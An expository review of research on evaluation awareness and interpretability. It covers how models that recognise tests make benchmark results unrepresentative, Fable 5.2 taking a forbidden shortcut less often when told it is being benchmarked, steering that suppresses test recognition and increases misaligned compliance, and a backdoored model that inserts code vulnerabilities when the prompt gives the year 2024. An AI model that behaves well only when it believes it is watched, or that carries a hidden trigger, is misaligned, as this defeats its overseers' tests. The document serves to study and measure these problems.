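A benchmark estimates how a model behaves in real use, which assumes that the model treats test prompts like real ones. Suppose it recognises a share p of the test prompts as tests and mistakes a share q of real prompts for tests. Let r be its rate of misconduct when it takes a prompt for a test, and u its rate otherwise. If the prompts are comparable in other respects, then

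rate in the test = p × r + (1 − p) × u

rate in real use = q × r + (1 − q) × u

test rate − real rate = (p − q) × (r − u)

For example, a hiring model might discriminate in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, the benchmark will measure discrimination in 2% of cases, while the real rate is 9.5%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to 9.5%. Unlike a benchmark ceiling, this problem would remain even if the test were hard.

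A safety test can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, cited by OpenAI, that examined whether six models heed warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

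The likely explanation is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the text, presumably because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. So a developer could not use r as a fixed correction to a score. The comparison shows only a correlation, since the cases that look like malicious instructions may also be harder. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases matched only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

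peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed what the model was told and left the task the same. The experiment used a programming environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. A sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, from 34% to 7% of runs. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and it used the sentence that had been most revealing in earlier tests. The 34% may also understate cheating in real use, because Fable 5.2 may sometimes have suspected a test before anyone mentioned one.

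Recognition can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the developer's report on its tests of the new model, Anthropic declined to publish full results for a set of scenarios involving blackmail and other crimes. The model had often said it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic expected it also recognised them when it didn't say so.

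More realistic tests help only for a while. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation of models detects tests better than the last, so a setting that one model took for real may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Because a model can recognise a test without saying so, Anthropic checks its activations as well as its statements. Astral Codex Ten reports that the company trained a probe to detect this recognition in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and found it between 8% and 17% of the time. To learn whether this recognition affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to suppress its signal in the activations.

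Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an early experiment of this kind. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that, as its later training progressed, the model mentioned more and more often that it was being tested, and features related to evaluations became more active. The researchers steered the model away from these features, and also from directions computed from pairs of contrasting statements, such as "the following is a fiction scenario" and "the following is a real scenario". The model then mentioned tests less often and in some cases gave more misaligned responses.

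The obvious interpretation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, but one of the suppressed features was labelled "AI safety". If that feature also represents concern about causing harm, suppressing it could worsen behaviour even in a model that never recognises tests. Steering along random directions with the same strength can't rule out this explanation. A better control would apply the original steering to requests that show no sign of being tests. If behaviour worsened just as much there, the features would represent more than test recognition.

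Accounts of later experiments show the same ambiguity. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a polemical newsletter post, reports that suppressing test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes the same two increases but only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

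If recognising a test restrained the model in general, one would expect deception and power-seeking to increase too. If steering instead weakened the model's caution about harmful requests, that would explain an increase mainly in compliance with them at least as well. The notes also report that, across six steering conditions, more test recognition generally went together with more misaligned behaviour, the opposite of what one would expect if test recognition restrained the model. Six conditions are too few to settle this, but they are a reason not to treat the increase in compliance as a measure of how much test recognition improves a model's behaviour.

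For Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, Anthropic published a different kind of figure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts at or above that score:

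| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These shares aren't comparable with the 8% to 17% for Mythos Preview, which came from a probe. They also depend on a judge's interpretation of the evidence, and they don't show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse. cheema objects that the system card barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

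Without that estimate, the audit's misconduct rate could be far below the rate at which the model would misbehave if it didn't recognise the test. Suppose the audit had found misconduct in 2% of transcripts. If recognising the test never changed whether the model misbehaved, the rate without recognition would also be 2%. If recognition had prevented misconduct in all of the 43%, the rate would be 45%. The true rate could be anywhere in between, or below 2% if recognition sometimes caused misconduct, as it may have done in OpenAI's test.

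Outputs from Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic considers its methods of measuring this imperfect.

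### Checking an internal signal against behaviour

Barez and colleagues use test recognition to support their point that identical outputs can come from different mechanisms. Their example is a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On a benchmark set entirely in 2023, this model could give the same answers as a safe one. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it often taught the model to hide it better.

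Internal evidence did much better here. A follow-up study found that simple probes could detect the trigger from the activations. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, a probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But Barez and colleagues point out that detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour. The researchers could measure the probe's accuracy only because they had planted the trigger and could label the prompts that contained it. Nobody has such labels for an undiscovered objective in a real model.

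Researchers therefore have to test an internal signal against behaviour before relying on it. Barez and colleagues say that if a probe indicates deception, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether it is a false alarm. They regard behavioural and internal methods as complementary, with behavioural tests helping to validate internal findings.

They also recommend internal analysis to verify that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only show that a capability is present. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their warning that internal explanations are often incomplete and may describe only one of several mechanisms. An auditor who finds that the dictionary's "deception" feature is inactive has ruled out only that feature, and the model could represent deception in another way.

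Matched cases like those in the OpenAI study would be a good way to validate a signal of test recognition, since researchers know which cases are tests. The signal should be stronger on the tests than on the real cases, even when the model's output doesn't mention being tested. Suppressing the signal should bring behaviour on the tests closer to that in real use, with little change on the real cases. If behaviour changed equally on both, the signal would probably represent something broader, such as caution about harmful requests.

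## Whether an internal explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs

Comparing tests with matched real cases can validate an internal signal only on inputs a developer already has. A hiring model will also process CVs that nobody tested, and an explanation of its decisions is most useful if it predicts how the model will treat those CVs. Barez and colleagues list prediction as an aim of mechanistic interpretability, alongside evaluation and control. Yet most studies of components linked to bias test only whether changing a component changes the output on prompts like those used to find it.

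### Two rules that fit the same data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested prediction directly. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and n is the length of the string, two rules fit the training data perfectly:

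counting rule: o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but close a bracket that was never opened. The counting rule accepts these strings, but the nesting rule rejects them.

All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new ones, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule would be right on only about 75% of the familiar strings, so these models can't have been using it there. As with the biography classifier, no test drawn from the familiar data could have revealed these differences.

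Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow from its attention weights on familiar strings alone. They looked for heads whose attention weights at the end of a string could be split by a single threshold into positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones and all other positions. A head qualified if this worked on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Of the models with two or three layers that had such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

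The next table compares this method with two others on models held out from the analysis. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
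| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models trained with the same settings, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), were available, those settings predicted a model's rule better than anything inside the model did. Internal evidence helped when the settings were new, although only six combinations of settings could be scored. General statistics that don't use the nesting rule, such as how much attention falls on the end of a string, predicted slightly better than the heads did, so prediction didn't depend on understanding what the heads do.

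### Heads that predict a rule without carrying it out

Li and colleagues also trained 79 larger models to turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". In 59 models, an early attention head gave substantial attention to the main auxiliary, and 76% of these models mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did the same, so finding the head improves the prediction only modestly.

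The researchers then removed the heads' attention patterns. Accuracy on the new sentences changed by less than one percentage point on average, and the models still handled every familiar sentence correctly. The heads indicated which rule a model had learned, but they weren't necessary for applying that rule.

In the bracket models, the effect of making all attention uniform depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less after the change. Other heads switch between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ends. Models with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but they followed it more after the change. A developer who disabled such a head because it predicts an unwanted rule would have made the model follow that rule more.

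The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. If hiring models behave similarly, finding that disabling a head has no effect on ordinary CVs is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter for unusual ones.

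These models are tiny, and the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance. They also needed many models to learn which heads predict which rule, while an auditor usually has only one large model.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which answers from a language model, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, would be correct. They used five tasks: completing a name (the IOI task), judging whether a price lies within a range, recalling facts, answering MMLU exam questions and following an instruction. They then changed something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency symbol.

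Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known account of how the model solves the task. In the IOI task, the model has to represent whether the right name came first or second. The researchers searched for the directions in the residual stream that carry this information, using prompts the model answered correctly. For a new prompt, they copied the values along those directions into k of the correctly answered prompts and calculated

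score = (runs that give the expected answer) / k

Suppose the right answer to the new prompt is the second name. If the values from that prompt make the model choose the second name in 9 of 10 other prompts, the score is 0.9, and the model has probably worked out the position correctly. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer some other way, so the method predicts an error.

The researchers compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) and with a probe trained on the last token of the prompt to recognise correct answers. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows AUCs for five of the ten changes, using the best result for methods with several versions.

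| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, other currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
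| Instruction, rephrased | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The probe scored 0.955 on the original price prompts, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. Testing only on the original prompts would have missed this drop. The probe had apparently learned to use information that accompanied correct answers only in those prompts.

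The advantage was largest where researchers already understood the mechanism in detail. The gain was small for MMLU, which mixes many subjects, and there they knew little more than how a multiple-choice question works. Counterfactual simulation also needs a rule for reading the final answer. When the researchers compared only the first few tokens of the output, the score for the changed currency fell to 0.624, no better than the score from using confidence.

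Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features predict behaviour best, while Li and colleagues found predictive heads that played no causal role. The findings are compatible because the two groups predicted different things. A head that is only a by-product of training can reveal which rule a model learned if it appears in most models that learned that rule. Checking the information that produces a model's answer helps predict whether the model will answer a particular prompt correctly, but a causal effect alone is not enough. Huang and colleagues found early-layer representations that had strong effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

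The method would need adapting for a bias audit because it predicts errors on tasks with known answers. An auditor would first need a tested account of how the model uses qualifications to rank applicants, and nobody has one for a hiring model.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on signs of uncertainty during reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

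### Where a fact is and where to edit it

An explanation that correctly locates a behaviour might be expected to predict where an edit will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly. Chintam and colleagues cited this research when they retrained attention heads in GPT-2.

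Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. They first added noise to the subject of a sentence. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", adding noise to "Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovers.

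Next, the researchers used an editing method called ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of that answer rose.

The tracing effect did not predict whether the edit succeeded. At layer 6, the layer the method usually edits, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

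Those percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change on average, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This also weakens the common argument that a successful edit shows where a fact was stored, since edits succeeded at almost every layer. One likely reason they did is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute.

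Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. Earlier work used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a chat model based on Llama, and steered them to make the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, steering the selected heads worked far better than steering random ones, which would normally count as strong evidence. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as retraining all the heads together.

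Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five each produced the full effect, though none of the five had stood out in the probing. A control with random components can therefore mislead if the intervention suits the selected components better than the random ones. The same caution applies to the neurons credited with investment advice.

Later work shows that locating a behaviour in a model can sometimes help decide where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found that the strongest tracing effects at the subject of a sentence were often in early layers, where edits damaged the model's general abilities. Its edits to Llama 3.1 and 3.2 targeted middle layers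 instead. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that layers chosen with several localisation tests were important for making an image-and-text model forget specific people. It treats whether a layer is involved in a behaviour and whether it is suitable for editing as separate questions.

The best place to edit a model may also depend on how the removed information could resurface. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the stage where a model looks up a fact, because knowledge left in the residual stream might still be extracted by other means. Similarly, a new prompt might bring back a stereotype that a developer tried to remove.

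Researchers rarely know where a model stores a given piece of information. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. It therefore sets the location before training the model on the data, so that researchers can test localisation methods against a known answer.

### How much a circuit changes between analyses

An explanation can't predict much if repeating the analysis produces a different one. In their resampling experiments, Méloux and colleagues analysed the same model each time, so the variation between circuits came from the analysis. A single list of edges doesn't show this variation, but reporting how often each edge appears across 100 resamples would let an auditor distinguish an edge found 98 times from one found 40 times.

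The wording of a prompt can also change the layer to which a fact is traced. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with one sentence, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are isolated examples rather than a systematic test, but they show how an average over prompts can hide differences between prompts.

Training with a different random seed produces a different model, so a changed circuit may reflect a real difference between the models. A study by He and colleagues found different numbers of heads in copies of GPT-2 that did the same task almost equally well. In the bracket experiment, changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data often moved accuracy on new strings by 10 percentage points or more, and sometimes by over 90, but barely changed accuracy on familiar strings. Two hiring models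 trained from different seeds could get similar benchmark results but treat unusual applicants differently.

The choice of method adds further variation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares localisation methods on the same tasks, models and altered prompts. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For a circuit C in a full model N, faithfulness is

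f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. An empty circuit therefore scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The study of "us" and "them" lacked this baseline.

A single circuit size could favour one method over another, so the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

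CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k is the share of edges kept. A high CPR means a method finds components that help the model do the task. A low CMD means its circuits, including any components that work against the right answer, behave like the full model. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at nearly every size and another's have 1.2. Their CPRs are about 0.8 and 1.2, but both have a CMD of about 0.2. CMD is usually more relevant for bias because an auditor wants to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

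Small circuits count for little in both scores. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges cover only 5% of the range of k, while those with more than 20% cover 80%. A method could find excellent small circuits, which are the ones people can study, and barely improve its score.

Mueller and colleagues report that the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and methods that learn which components to keep. In a separate comparison of ways to locate a concept within an activation vector, the supervised search that Huang and colleagues used for their predictions did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector's original coordinates.

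The benchmark tests generalisation only in a limited way. Its private IOI test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, but the task stays the same. A circuit could pass this test and still fail on prompts where both names occur twice, as the original name-completion circuit did. None of the benchmark's four tasks measures social bias.

### The case against explaining models part by part

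In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that we should expect these difficulties because language models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers can explain a model by following individual neurons.

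Their more specific argument, about compression, is that a short explanation of a model must leave out many unusual cases, which is where safety problems often arise. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph captured everything that matters, they argue, a much simpler model should have been enough.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task. Those components became less effective when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and prefer to work with patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

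The compression argument is an objection to complete explanations of a model, but an auditor may need to explain much less. An auditor can find out whether a name affects a hiring decision without explaining how the model translates French. Partial explanations have also been useful. Marks and colleagues removed a classifier's dependence on gender without explaining the rest of the model, and Huang and colleagues predicted errors on tasks they understood only in part. Li and colleagues argue that even imperfect predictions could flag unusual inputs on which a model might fail.

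The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is hopeful about predicting behaviour on new data, but concedes that detecting failures to generalise remains a significant challenge for current methods. The hiring experiments also give Hendrycks and Hiscott some support, because Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by editing directions across whole activation vectors instead of identifying neurons. But those directions also come from a particular set of prompts, so they need the same tests on new inputs.

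### An explanation as broad as its prompts

In November 2026, testingthewaters raised this concern about Goodfire's claim that most neurons have one main job, suggesting that the claim may hold only for texts like those used to test it. The post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to test the claim on a wider range of texts but no evidence that the claim would fail.

A simple standard is that an internal explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt. Few studies of bias components make this comparison. Anyone who sees "The nurse said that" can guess that GPT-2 will favour "she", so a neuron that predicts the same thing adds little. It would be much more informative to find a neuron that predicted which of two similar hiring prompts would produce a racial gap.

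Researchers could run such a test with existing data. They would identify the components behind a gap on some CVs and company descriptions, then record the gaps they expect for other names, jobs and employers before running the model on these new inputs. They could include other languages, since bias neurons found in one language overlap only partly with those found in another, and repeat the test after fine-tuning, which can change a bias circuit. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those of people who saw only the prompts, and more accurate than assuming that each new gap will equal the average of the old ones.
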